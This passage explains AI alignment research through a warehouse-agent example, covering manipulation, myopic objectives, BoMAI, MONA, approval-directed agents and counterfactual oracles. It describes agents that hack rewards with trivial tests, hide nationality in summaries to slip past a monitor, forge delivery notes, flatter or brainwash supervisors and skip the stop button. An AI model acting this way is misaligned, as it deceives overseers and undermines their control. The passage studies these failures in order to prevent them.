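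Byrnes considers the problem unsolved and possibly unsolvable. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (2026), he argues that people distinguish counsel from manipulation by asking whose free will an action came from. If Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, people attribute the action to Bob. This assumes that a person's wants have no causes, which is false. People also tend to call an influence "counsel" when they like it and "manipulation" when they don't.

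Byrnes goes through the more precise definitions he can find and rejects each for his purposes:

- **What the person would have wanted if the AI had done nothing.** Plain facts can change what someone wants, so this test would penalize telling the truth.
- **What the person would want after ideal reflection.** This might work as a definition, but Byrnes doesn't know of a reward function that would give a brain-like agent such an abstract aim.
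- **Whether the person still pursues goals in clever, unpredictable ways.** Someone whom an AI had brainwashed into loving paperclips could still do that.
- **Whether the AI was trying to produce a particular change of mind.** Byrnes finds this attractive, but he thinks a brain-like agent can't explain a difficult new idea unless it cares whether the listener ends up understanding it, and beliefs and desires are hard to separate.

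He rejects penalties on large impacts as well, since good advice can also have large effects.

#### Three replies

John Wentworth answers that a useful definition probably exists even though nobody has found it. He suggests that general intelligence works by breaking problems into subproblems and passing them to parts of the same system. If the part working on one subgoal could rewrite the goals of the others, the system would stop working. Any capable mind must therefore have some way to keep its parts from manipulating one another, and people might be able to copy it. Wentworth admits that this argument doesn't identify the method.

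Byrnes doubts that minds have such separate parts. Someone drying a sweater for a party still has the party in mind and wants to look nice, so they avoid shrinking the sweater. A commenter objected that people often get absorbed in a subgoal and forget its purpose. Byrnes agreed, but said they later notice the failure and learn from it. Even if Wentworth is right about minds, a rule that protects subgoals serving one shared goal might not apply to a person whose goals are still forming.

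Max Harms, who works on corrigibility (the willingness to accept correction or shutdown), had proposed the do-nothing comparison as a stopgap. He replied that it applies only to *terminal* values, the things a person wants for their own sake. The AI may tell someone that a store is closed, which changes their plan, but it shouldn't tell them harrowing stories about pigs that change how much they care about pigs. Harms accepted that a series of true facts can warp someone's values, and he wants the AI to avoid that too. Byrnes conceded that he might have overstated his objection. But he only has ideas for giving a brain-like agent goals that are simple and concrete, tied directly to people's feelings, or checkable by calculation, and the line between a person's terminal values and their plans is none of these. Harms had already acknowledged that the stopgap would also discourage harmless conversations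 about the history of philosophy.

Jacob Cannell proposed in 2022 that AI should maximize people's empowerment, meaning their ability to achieve whatever goals they turn out to have. Byrnes understood him to mean that an AI would learn to protect itself from manipulation and then extend this protection to people. Cannell says that wasn't quite his view. He agrees that an AI serving human empowerment might sometimes find that manipulating people is the best way to increase their long-term potential. But he thinks every approach to alignment faces this tradeoff, as parents do with their children. His reply defends empowerment against the charge that it is unusually flawed, but it doesn't give programmers a test for manipulation that they could put in the code.

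Other commenters thought ordinary human judgment could settle most cases. A user could tell the AI to report anything the user might consider manipulative, and then say where to draw the line. Another commenter replied that an AI with its own goal could keep people from asking whether it was manipulating them, or choose methods that the user wouldn't recognize as manipulation.

### What better prediction of people changes

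After years in the warehouse, a brain-like agent would have a far better model of the supervisor than a noisy-rationality formula. It might learn that the supervisor misjudges reloading times, and stop inferring that the supervisor wants trucks to leave late. It could also tell the supervisor about things the supervisor hasn't seen, which would leave fewer cases where one of them has to act on information the other lacks.

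The same knowledge changes how the agent treats the stop button. Suppose the supervisor errs 2 percent of the time in the morning and 25 percent of the time at the end of a double shift. An agent that is 90 percent sure of its plan waits for approval in the morning, when waiting is worth 8.8 and acting is worth 7. At the end of the double shift, waiting is worth only 6.3, so the agent acts without asking. If its estimates are right, the warehouse runs better. But the stop button then works only at certain hours, and it could stop working at other hours if the agent misjudges how tired the supervisor is.

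Better prediction doesn't show which behavior is a mistake, because that depends on the normative assumptions. It also makes manipulation easier, since an agent that can predict which explanation will clear up a confusion can often predict which one will change the supervisor's mind. Byrnes adds that the better an agent can model someone, the less sense it makes to see their choices as free of outside causes. The ordinary concept of manipulation depends on seeing choices that way, so the concept may influence the agent's plans less and less. People who become skilled at influencing others tend to call what they do inspiration or leadership. Byrnes fears that an agent with its own long-term goals could describe its influence in the same way while gradually shifting the norms it was supposed to follow. He isn't sure this would happen, but he is looking for a safeguard he can reason about more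 easily.

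## Limiting how far ahead the agent optimizes

When the agent nudges the supervisor toward speed for six months, it puts some effort into each morning report in order to get easier goals later. Programmers who can't define manipulation could try to remove the incentive for such plans by giving the agent a *myopic objective*, one that gives no credit for consequences beyond a short horizon.

Designers could limit how far ahead the agent optimizes by lowering the discount factor γ. Suppose the agent can have 1 unit of reward now or 10 units five steps later. With γ at 0.9, the later reward is worth 10 × 0.9⁵ = 5.9, so the agent waits. With γ at 0.5 it is worth 0.3, and with γ at 0 it is worth nothing, so in both cases the agent takes the 1 unit. Only a γ of 0 makes the agent ignore later rewards of any size, because at 0.5 a reward of 1,000 five steps away is still worth 31.

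Programmers could also divide the agent's life into closed episodes, such as work shifts, and have it maximize the reward of the current one. Rewards would count in full until the shift ends and not at all afterward. Or they could change the learning rule so that each action gets credit only for the reward on its own step. An action that leads to 10 units of reward five steps later would get no credit for them.

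An agent that counts only the next hour's reward gains nothing by copying itself to an outside server or befriending a technician who might be useful next month. It also has no reason to stop its supervisor from being persuaded by a good argument, whereas an agent rewarded for preserving people's preferences would. But a myopic agent will still scheme when the reward comes within the hour, for example by hiding a breakage. Training can also produce farsighted behavior that the programmers thought they had ruled out.

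### Learners that still invest in their own future

A news recommender scored on predicting clicks can improve its score by learning its users' tastes or by changing its users so that they are easier to predict. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied whether short-sighted learners change their own future inputs in this way. In their simplest test of a reinforcement learner, the agent repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect. Cooperating lowers the current reward by 0.5 and raises the next step's reward by 1. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per step, and one that always defects averages −0.5. With the discount factor γ at 0, the agent should always defect, because only the current step's reward counts.

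A basic learner defected almost every time, but Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, cooperated 80 to 90 percent of the time in three of five runs, even with γ at 0. An agent that is cooperating now was usually cooperating a step ago, so it tends to get a reward of 0 when it cooperates, while an agent in a run of defections tends to get −0.5. Q-learning can't separate the effect of the previous action from that of the present one, so it attributes the difference to the present action.

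Selection among learners had a similar effect. Krueger and colleagues trained groups of myopic agents and regularly replaced the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. Agents that tended to cooperate kept benefiting from their own earlier cooperation, so they scored well and were copied. Large groups and frequent replacement made this worse. If warehouse programmers tried many settings and kept the version with the best quarterly figures, they would be selecting for performance over a quarter, regardless of the value of γ in the code.

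To fix this, Krueger and colleagues rotated the agents through separate copies of the environment, so that each agent's investments benefited the next agent to arrive. This reduced cooperation to nearly the normal level in most settings, though it still reached 20 percent with small groups and constant replacement. Rotation didn't work in a simulated news service, where selection had made users' interests drift faster.

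### An agent in a sealed room

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) uses physical confinement to enforce the horizon. The agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. If the operator presses the button that opens the door, the episode ends before the door moves, and the agent gets 0 for any remaining steps. The agent maximizes only the current episode's reward. It can affect the outside world only through the operator, and that reward is fixed by the time the operator leaves.

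BoMAI explores by letting a human mentor choose its actions for a whole episode. It does this more often when it expects to learn more. Cohen and colleagues prove that it eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor and needs the mentor less and less. The proof in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021) limits the expected sum of the squared exploration probabilities to

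η × (entropy of the agent's initial beliefs) / (w(mentor) × w(world))

where η is a constant that controls how readily the agent explores. The two weights are the probabilities it initially gave to the mentor's true behavior and to the true model of the world. If each is one in a billion, the limit is 10¹⁸ times the numerator, so "eventually" could be a very long time.

Physical containment leaves a gap in the safety argument because the agent could be wrong about what determines its reward. The operator types the reward, and the computer stores it in memory. As long as nobody has tampered with the memory, "my reward is what the operator types" and "my reward is what the memory holds" fit the agent's experience equally well. An agent that believed the second could try to persuade the operator to leave and start something that would later alter the memory. Cohen and colleagues therefore make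 the agent favor models that need little memory to predict what happens during an episode. A model that needs ℓ memory cells gets an initial weight proportional to βˡ. If β is 0.5, ten extra cells cut the weight by a factor of 1,024. Cohen and colleagues assume that any accurate model in which the agent's actions affect its reward through the outside world needs more cells than a true model, which doesn't have to simulate changes outside until the door opens.

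Under that assumption, the probability that the agent eventually settles on harmless models approaches 1 as β approaches 0. The theorem doesn't specify when this happens, and it doesn't cover earlier episodes. It also requires that nobody has tampered with the computer and that the true world is among the models the agent considers. The second condition makes the algorithm hopelessly impractical, since the agent has to simulate whole worlds. The evidence for the memory assumption is slight. Among better-performing game-playing programs, those in larger environments used more memory.

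BoMAI would still prefer a convincing answer to a correct one. Cohen and colleagues don't consider this dangerous, because people could discover the mistake and try again. That is reasonable for a faulty proof, but less so for a warehouse plan that the company carries out before anyone notices the flaw.

### MONA

A warehouse agent can't work in a sealed room, and with γ at 0 it would never prepare for tomorrow. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose getting the foresight from an overseer. MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. In each state s, the agent learns to take the action a with the highest value of

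r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. No reward from a later step enters the sum.

Suppose the warehouse agent could ask a technician to move the breakage sensor. The move causes delays that reduce the agent's reward by 1, but the sensor then misses one broken item a day for 20 days, sparing the agent a penalty of 5 each time. Without discounting, an ordinary learner that tries this gains 99 and learns to do it again. Under MONA, the agent's reward for the request is −1 plus whatever value the supervisor assigns to it. If the supervisor sees no point in moving the sensor, the agent learns not to ask, even if the supervisor never suspects a trick. The agent still has a reason to make its requests sound good, but no reason to favor this one over others it could make sound equally good.

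Farquhar and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments, giving both methods the same feedback in each.

In the first, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model checked whether the tests were correct but not whether they covered the problem, so trivially easy tests could pass the check. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was writing such tests. For a problem about sorting a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and submitted code that returned its input unchanged. MONA's agent earned less training reward but did better on a separate set of good tests.

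In the second environment, a language model summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the application from the summary alone. A monitor penalized any reference to nationality. The researchers built the data so that comparing income with expenses gave the right answer 70 percent of the time, while nationality gave it every time. With +1 for a right decision and −1 for a wrong one, an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The ordinary agent beat this limit by conveying nationality through the tone of its summaries, which the monitor rarely detected. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, the ordinary agent's score dropped sharply. MONA's agent scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality didn't affect its score.

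The researchers later found that in one run they had accidentally rewarded the agent for mentioning nationality, but it still hid this information. In a follow-up post, *MONA three month later*, they suggest that the model's earlier safety training had made it reluctant to mention nationality openly. Programmers therefore can't assume that an agent will reason openly just because they don't penalize it for doing so.

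The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a 4 × 4 grid where an agent earns a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, so the agent can earn more by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing in both. When the agent was a neural network, ordinary training produced this hack in 91.5 percent of cases, while MONA produced the intended behavior in 99.9 percent. MONA also removed the hack from an agent that initially used it every time, so its effect isn't limited to steering exploration away from the hack.

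#### Where the protection ends

MONA works only if approval is based on judging an action in advance. When Farquhar and colleagues instead based approval of each loan summary on how well a frozen model then decided, the agent learned to influence that model through tone, and the hack returned. Approval from a very accurate forecaster would cause the same problem, since the forecaster could predict that a hack would score well without recognizing it as a hack.

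The method also can't stop a hack that fits within one step, such as code that lists the expected answer to each test. Programmers have to choose steps small enough to judge. They can let the agent optimize several steps ahead to make it more capable, but in the grid this also made hacking more common. The agent could safely optimize further ahead when blocking the camera took more boxes, but in a warehouse nobody would know how many steps the shortest hack takes.

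Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tested MONA with an imperfect overseer. The original grid experiment computed approval from a policy known to behave well. Heath replaced that policy with two learned classifiers, one predicting the intended behavior and one predicting the hack, and used the difference between their predictions as approval. The best run never hacked, but it did the intended task only 11.9 percent of the time. It had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original. Because the agent failed at nearly everything, it had little opportunity to hack, so the result leaves open whether a learned overseer can make MONA both safe and useful. Heath also confirmed the original figures of 91.5 and 99.9 percent from the published data, without repeating the full training.

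### A short horizon in a brain-like agent

A horizon is a number or a clock, so programmers can set one without finding any concept in the agent's world model, but they have to decide which part of the agent it applies to. In the earlier planning example, restocking beat dispatching every robot by 28.8 to 24 because the critic valued full shelves. If the planner ignores the critic and counts only the next two hours, dispatching wins by 7.8 to 4.5, and the agent keeps choosing it until the shelves are empty. MONA would keep the short horizon and rely on the supervisor's approval to add enough value to restocking for it to win.

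If the programmers set γ to 0 in the critic's learning rule, the critic would learn only from immediate rewards, but the agent could still come to want things in the distant future. In Byrnes's cake example, one immediate reward produced a lasting goal because the critic attached value to a concept that isn't tied to a particular time. Likewise, an agent rewarded within seconds for each sign of the supervisor's approval could come to want approval in general, and a plan to secure approval for years could appeal to it as soon as it thought of the plan.

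In a textbook critic, γ = 0 would work against this, because every hour of scheming without reward would pull the scheme's value toward zero. But in Byrnes's account, the steering part mostly defers to the critic on long-range plans, so the critic has no error to learn from and the desire survives. Programmers could forbid this deference, but then the agent would lose interest in every long project unless someone approved of it at each stage. Nobody has built such an agent, so the strength of the effect is unknown. *MONA three month later* acknowledges that MONA doesn't directly address goal misgeneralization, the failure at issue here.

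Closed episodes have a related weakness. A new shift resets the reward total, but the agent keeps its memories, habits and desires. If it disconnects a sensor every evening and every morning is easy, its critic may credit the easy mornings to whatever it does then, as Q-learning did in Krueger and colleagues' test. Rotating agents among warehouses would weaken the link between an agent's evening actions and its mornings, but each agent would arrive without knowing the building or the staff.

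Byrnes discussed the idea behind MONA before it had that name. In *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"*, he lists confining the AI while it is thinking as one of the parts the idea depends on, and notes that it doesn't aim to be a complete solution. An agent that exchanges messages with suppliers all day is hard to confine in this way, and without confinement it could act on a plan before the overseer sees it.

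### The cost in competence

Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA does at least as well as an expert if approval equals the future reward that the expert would earn from the resulting state. MONA can do better because it picks the best next step instead of copying the expert's. But it can't learn a strategy whose benefits the overseer doesn't foresee. AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol at first looked like a blunder to top players, so an overseer would probably have scored it badly. A warehouse agent that discovered a strange but excellent shelf layout would have to explain the layout well enough for the supervisor to see why it should work.

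In a discussion of *MONA managed myopia with approval feedback*, a commenter worried that agents would simply learn to please their judges. Another replied that people are easier to fool about the result of a weeks-long task than about a single step. That favors short steps, but someone or something must then judge far more of them. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems, because they think developers can still detect and fix most reward hacking. They warn that the longest step that is safe to approve might be very short for a strongly superhuman agent.

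## Approval-directed agents

MONA adds an overseer's approval to an ordinary reward. The approval-directed agent that Paul Christiano proposed in 2014 uses approval alone. Christiano describes a human overseer, Hugh, and an agent, Arthur. Before each action, Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate every option if he considered it at length, and then takes the option with the highest expected rating:

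chosen action = the action a that maximizes E[rating Hugh would give a, after reflection]

The consequences of an action matter only to the extent that Hugh would consider them. If Arthur plays chess, it makes the moves that Hugh would think were good, even if it can find better ones.

### A forged delivery note

Suppose the warehouse robots smash a crate of glassware overnight. The agent can report the accident, or it can forge a note from the carrier to make it look as if the crate arrived broken. It estimates a 95 percent chance that the forgery would go unnoticed.

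An agent that maximizes future approval predicts how its supervisor will rate its work that evening. If it reports honestly, the supervisor will be annoyed and give it 6 out of 10. If it forges a note, there is a 95% chance that the supervisor will believe the note and give it 9, and a 5% chance that the supervisor will see through it and give it 0. Forging therefore has an expected rating of 0.95 × 9 = 8.55, so the agent forges the note.

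An approval-directed agent instead estimates how the supervisor would rate each option this morning if the supervisor knew everything relevant that the agent knows. The supervisor would give reporting an 8 and forging a 0, so the agent reports the accident. If both agents became perfect forgers, the value of forging would rise to 9 for the first agent but stay at 0 for the approval-directed agent.

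The two designs are easy to confuse when the agent has to learn the ratings from examples. In one version Christiano sketched, the supervisor can enter a rating at any time, including after the action, and the agent predicts that rating. If the supervisor reads a forged note and types 9, the agent learns that forging notes earns a 9. Christiano said he wouldn't use this version where the stakes were high. To avoid the problem, programmers have to collect ratings before the agent acts, and the supervisor has to know that the note is a forgery. The second requirement, known as *informed oversight*, is hard to meet if the agent can pass on only a summary of what it knows.

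### What the overseer has to judge

Christiano argued that people can judge actions much more easily than outcomes. An overseer judging a whole future might have to settle every open question about what kind of society people want, but needs to know only what the agent knows to judge an action. If one of two boxes contains a diamond, for example, the overseer only has to work out which box is more likely to contain it, given the agent's evidence.

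The overseer also has to choose the rating scale carefully. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1 percent chance of collapsing, and believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives the best action a 1 and every other action a 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour has 0.01, so Arthur drives across. If Hugh instead gives the detour 0.999 whether or not the bridge would hold, and gives driving across a 1 if it holds and a 0 if it doesn't, Arthur takes the detour, because its expected rating is 0.999 and driving across still has 0.99.

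Christiano expected mistakes in an approval-directed system to be mild. A supervisor who rates carelessly gets a careless agent, whereas an agent with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the error. The approval-directed agent would also stop when told to, provided the supervisor would rate stopping highest, even if it was sure it could do better by continuing. An assistance-game agent that was equally sure might continue.

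The drawback is that the agent acts only on ideas that look good to both it and the overseer. Christiano hoped to raise this limit with Iterated Distillation and Amplification (IDA), in which copies of the current agent repeatedly help the overseer judge a slightly stronger successor. Byrnes (2026), in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, doubts that any such algorithm would work well enough to matter for superintelligence, but wants to keep the idea of approval direction.

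### Demski's parallel

An agent is *wireheading* when it gets reward by tampering with the source of the reward. The term comes from the idea of running a wire into the brain's pleasure center. In *Stable Pointers to Value II*, Abram Demski (2018) distinguishes an easy and a hard version of this problem and suggests that the same kind of remedy might work for both.

| Problem | What the agent maximizes | What it has a reason to do | Remedy |
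|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | The output of its utility function | Edit the function | Judge plans by the current function |
| Hard | A human's evaluation | Deceive or manipulate the human | Judge plans as the current human would |

Current-reward-function planning is a version of the first remedy. Under the second remedy, the supervisor evaluates a plan to brainwash them before it is carried out, and so scores it badly. Demski counts assistance games among the agents that solve only the easy problem. They still need a definition of how much the human likes a plan, and an agent can usually manipulate whatever the definition refers to.

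Demski raises two difficulties with the second remedy. The first is whether anyone can trust a learned model of the human supervisor's judgment. The planner has to rely on such a model, which can be wrong, because an agent considers far too many plans for the supervisor to judge personally. Byrnes points out that even one person considers several plans a second, or millions a year, and that an AGI's plans would also be expressed in its own inscrutable concepts.

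More training examples won't necessarily fix the stand-in. Demski imagines using labeled examples to teach a system what building a bridge means. The idea "whatever people labeled as building a bridge" will always fit the labels at least as well as "building a bridge". No further example can rule it out, since nobody can label the same example both positive and negative. Similarly, a stand-in could learn "actions the supervisor marked as approved" when the programmers meant "actions the supervisor would approve of". Demski suggests asking people about imaginary worlds in which nobody is labeling anything, but the agent would then have to explain its concepts in terms those people could understand.

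The second difficulty is how such an agent could compete with systems that plan ahead. Byrnes describes this as a limit on the supervisor's knowledge. An agent inventing new nanotechnology might consider exploring "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances", a phrase he made up. A faithful copy of today's supervisor would not know what that meant, so it couldn't rate the plan.

### Pride as a working example

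In 2021 Byrnes set approval signals aside. He distinguished three motives for being helpful: a person might enjoy praise and dread getting caught misbehaving, enjoy seeing others happy, or like being a helpful person. He expected approval signals to produce the first motive, which would lead an agent to deceive its supervisor as soon as it had a plan good enough to escape blame. He thought approval could work if the supervisor could see that the agent was doing the right thing for the right reason, but he didn't know how to make an agent that transparent.

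The third motive looked more promising, but Byrnes couldn't see how to install it. Showing the agent a video of Alice manipulating Bob might teach it to dislike watching manipulation, but not necessarily to dislike manipulating people itself.

In his 2026 essay, Byrnes argues that the third motive develops out of other people's approval, and he traces it to an innate drive that he calls *Approval Reward*. *Social drives 1* (2025) describes it as the drive that makes people want their friends and idols to like them, find them impressive and give them credit for helping. It works when someone believes that a person they like is thinking well of them. It is therefore about oneself from the start, which may offer a way around the problem with the video. Because it responds to thoughts, it also works when the other person is absent, dead or fictional.

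Byrnes illustrates this with Alex, who greatly admires Hugh and wants his approval. Hugh prizes honesty, so Alex might win his approval by tricking him into thinking Alex is honest. But when Alex considers this plan, he imagines Hugh being appalled by it. The thought immediately feels bad, so Alex tends to drop the plan. In effect, Alex judges his plans as the current Hugh would, which is the second remedy in Demski's parallel.

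Byrnes takes this to show that the remedy is compatible with powerful general intelligence. It is weaker evidence of how strong the remedy is. He grants that other motives can outweigh the imagined Hugh's approval, and many people do deceive those they admire. He also says he doesn't know whether the human case offers a solution to either of Demski's difficulties.

Pride may get around the second difficulty, but it has a drawback. A physicist might take pride in acting as Jesus or a cartoon character would want, though neither could assess a paper on string theory. The imagined admirer judges the physicist's conduct, and other motives guide the physics. Similarly, a warehouse agent that took pride in honesty could refuse to lie about a shelving design its supervisor didn't understand, but that pride wouldn't help it notice that the shelves were going to collapse.

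The reward can also count both for and against the same plan. Suppose the thought of the supervisor's praise after a successful forgery is worth +4 to the agent, and the thought of the supervisor's opinion of forgery is worth −10. An agent that has both thoughts drops the plan because the total is −6, but one that thinks only of the praise goes ahead. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes observes that people constantly choose between empathizing with someone and shutting them out, partly according to which feels better. An agent could likewise learn to shut out the supervisor.

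### Sycophancy and brainwashing

Using approval as a reward doesn't guarantee an approval-directed agent, because the critic could learn to value approval itself. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* predicts that such an agent would be sycophantic if it wanted immediate approval and would brainwash people if it wanted eventual approval. If a supervisor asks whether a new conveyor is safe, the sycophantic agent gives whatever answer will please the supervisor. An agent that wants eventual approval has a reason to spend months or years turning the supervisor into someone who is delighted with everything it does.

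People often can't tell when a pleasing answer is wrong. Byrnes points out that AI alignment experts disagree about which plans would work, so some of them must find incorrect plans convincing.

Making the agent proud of being helpful might not prevent sycophancy either. Most people don't find it helpful when someone keeps arguing after being asked to drop the subject, so an agent with an ordinary idea of helpfulness would leave the supervisor's mistake uncorrected. Byrnes considers the reply that a sycophantic agent could still do useful work on tasks whose results people can check. That would include much of the work in a warehouse, but he doubts it would include what he most wants from the first brain-like AGI, a way to protect the world from more dangerous successors.

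### Plans that exploit the rater's mistakes

Even an agent that judges plans by the right criterion can choose badly if its learned rater misjudges them. Suppose every available plan deserves a 5, and the rater's errors are random and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The highest-rated of 10 plans will then score about 6.5 on average, and the highest-rated of a million will score about 9.9. The extra search finds only larger rating errors. Real errors would probably be worse, because they wouldn't be random and a capable planner could learn where they were.

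An early critic of Christiano's proposal imagined a perfect simulation of Hugh rating every possible sequence of actions, and predicted that the search would find a sequence whose description brainwashed him into approving. One reply was to have the agent search only over single actions, which leaves less room for manipulation. Another was to make the overseer smarter than the process that generates the options. Christiano also proposed that approval should govern the agent's internal steps. Arthur would perform a calculation because Hugh would approve of performing it, and Hugh wouldn't approve of a search for his own blind spots. The critic answered that this only moves the errors to the internal steps, since something still has to predict Hugh's opinion of each one.

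Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, later argued that the flaw is built into approval direction. An agent trained to get high scores from a rater will learn about the rater and make plans such as studying the rater's code, whereas an agent trained to want diamonds will make plans about diamonds and has no particular reason to look for ways to fool itself. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied that both agents choose plans according to the output of some learned evaluation. He thought the comparison depends on how training instills the right values, which Turner had left open.

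How far Turner's objection applies to a brain-like agent may depend on how the programmers use the rater. If the planner searches for the plan the rater scores highest, the objection applies directly. If the rater only supplies a reward as thoughts occur, the agent might come to value honesty, or whatever thoughts the rater mistakes for honesty.

### What corrects an imagined supervisor

Wei Dai, a longtime writer on alignment, asked Byrnes what would happen if imagined approval drifted away from what is actually good. A real supervisor can object, but an imagined one changes only when the agent's beliefs do, so Dai saw no feedback that would correct the error. Dai also couldn't think of anyone working on philosophy or long-term strategy who was motivated mainly by the imagined approval of historical or fictional figures. The people doing this work seemed to want approval from living people.

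Byrnes answered that he wasn't offering a plan. His argument needed only that some people sometimes act on their self-image, even when they are confident that nobody will find out or that the people they care about most will despise them for it. If brains can do this, researchers can study how, much as the Wright brothers learned from soaring birds and then built something that didn't look like a bird. This defends the research but doesn't answer Dai's question about feedback.

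*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* returns to the issue a few months later, in a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist who both speak for Byrnes. The pessimist says that people need occasional real approval and a real chance of getting caught, and that they go wrong in isolation or with unchecked power. The optimist cites Lee Kuan Yew, who held great power in Singapore for 30 years and, in the optimist's view, stayed fairly sane and humble. The optimist adds that if people do need such contact, programmers might find the setting responsible and change it. The pessimist suspects that the need runs deeper, because an imagined supervisor raises the same dilemma as a deception classifier. The agent has to either keep updating the imagined supervisor, even from praise won by lying, or let it go out of date.

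A commenter on the 2026 essay suggested that an agent could also start to seek the approval of other AIs and drift along with them. If agents in forty warehouses exchanged messages all day, they might come to care more about one another's opinions than about their supervisors'.

### Person-first and desire-first pride

Byrnes also considered at length whether pride would survive a large imbalance of power. When he is tempted to lie, he pictures getting caught and feeling ashamed. A far more capable agent might find getting caught too implausible to picture, and then nothing would stop it from lying. But he noticed that he worries about being caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't much mind, and that he hardly worries about annoying people by disagreeing openly. He concluded that his real motive is pride in being honest and correct. He thinks such a motive can survive an imbalance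 of power, but only if it develops in the right way.

He describes two ways it can develop, using the example of Bob, who becomes a proud wine connoisseur. In *person-first* pride, Bob's friends and favorite celebrities love wine, and he takes it up because he wants to be someone they would admire. In *desire-first* pride, Bob already loves the taste. He comes to admire other people who are excited about wine, and then feels proud to be the kind of person they would admire.

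Person-first pride matches Christiano's design more closely, and it gives programmers an obvious place to intervene. They could train a classifier to recognize the supervisor on video and make the agent care about that person's approval. The supervisor would then set problems and praise good solutions. But the programmers couldn't control which aspect of the supervisor's approval the agent learned from. All of the praise would involve a pleased supervisor, but only some of it would follow honest work. As in his argument against early stopping, Byrnes expects the agent to learn to seem honest before it learns to be honest, so it would lie whenever lying earned more approval.

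Byrnes therefore leans toward the desire-first route. Programmers would give the agent an innate dislike of confusion and delight in understanding, and hope that these would grow into pride in telling other people the truth clearly. The dislike of confusion wouldn't make the agent safe by itself, since a scheming agent also wants to understand its situation. Safety would have to come from the social pride, and Byrnes is unsure how that pride develops from the dislike of confusion. He suspects some kind of cross-talk between thinking about a subject and thinking about other people. His pessimist calls the scheme a Rube Goldberg plan and doubts that it would keep working in an agent that could modify itself.

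The evidence for this route is thin and comes largely from Byrnes's account of his own temperament. He admits that the route may appeal to him partly because it is familiar. It also gives up much of what made approval direction attractive. Christiano's agent would stop because its overseer wanted it to, but an agent that took pride in honesty might continue and openly explain why. Byrnes still prefers a blunt truth-seeker to a helpful assistant. He concedes that a truth-seeker could probably convince people of anything, so programmers who got its motives slightly wrong might not find out from talking to it.

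## Oracles scored only when nobody reads the answer

Programmers worried about a persuasive agent could restrict it to answering questions. Researchers call such a system an *oracle*. The restriction isn't enough by itself, because answers affect what people do.

Suppose a supervisor asks an oracle each week how many parcels the warehouse will ship, and the oracle's reward is minus the square of its error. An honest forecast of 1,000 has an expected penalty of 2,500, because shipments vary with a standard deviation of 50. If the oracle instead forecasts zero and adds an alarming story about a fire risk, the supervisor may close the building. If that happens, the forecast comes true and the penalty is zero. Rewarding accuracy alone creates this incentive, because the supervisor's reaction is part of what the oracle has to predict.

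### The erasure procedure

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a *counterfactual oracle*, which earns a score only for answers that can't influence anyone. Each round has four steps:

1. The supervisor asks a question with a measurable answer, and the oracle answers it.
2. A random device decides whether to erase the answer, with a probability of, say, 1 percent.
3. If the device erases the answer, nobody ever sees it. An automated system waits for the outcome, compares it with the answer and issues the reward.
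4. Otherwise the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and only then does the supervisor read the answer.

The reward is

I × S(F, o)

where I is 1 if the device erases the answer and 0 if not, F is the true value and o is the oracle's answer. S is a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that the oracle gets the highest expected score by reporting the value it really expects. Minus the squared error is one such rule. Since only erased answers count, the best answer is the expected value of F given that nobody reads it.

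The fire story now scores badly. In the 1 percent of cases that count, the warehouse stays open and ships about 1,000 parcels, so a forecast of zero loses about a million points. In the other 99 percent, closing the warehouse earns the oracle nothing. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and that some answer would persuade people to release it. Even then, the oracle gains nothing from giving that answer, because its round ends before anyone reads it.

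Learning is slow under this scheme. At a 1 percent erasure rate, 2,000 questions yield about 20 scored answers, and asking that many would take 38 years at one question a week. Asking many questions in each round helps, since the oracle can be rewarded with the sum of its scores. Raising the rate to 10 percent would yield about 200 scored answers but leave the supervisor without a forecast one week in ten. The supervisor also can't ask a second oracle the same question after an erasure, because the first oracle could foresee this and would then predict a world in which people had read the second oracle's answer.

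### What the answers are good for

In a toy experiment, Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 companies. If nobody read the forecast, a company earned a fixed base profit. If people read it, the company earned 70 percent of that base plus 60 percent of the forecast. For a company with a base of 6, the oracle learned to predict 6, but the profit was 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8 once people read the forecast. The network's error fell to zero on unread answers but not on read ones. An oracle scored on read answers would have settled on 10.5, the forecast that matches the profit after people read it (4.2 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5).

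A counterfactual forecast is therefore most useful when reading it has little effect on the outcome, as with the weather on a delivery route, or when the supervisor wants a warning. If the oracle predicts 300 breakages next month, the supervisor can repair the conveyor and prove the forecast wrong. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that forecasts of risks ought to be self-negating in this way. But the oracle can't predict how well its own advice would work if the supervisor followed it, because its forecasts assume that nobody has read the advice. Somebody must also measure the outcome when the device erases the answer, so asking whether a new packing material works is useful only if the staff test it in those cases.

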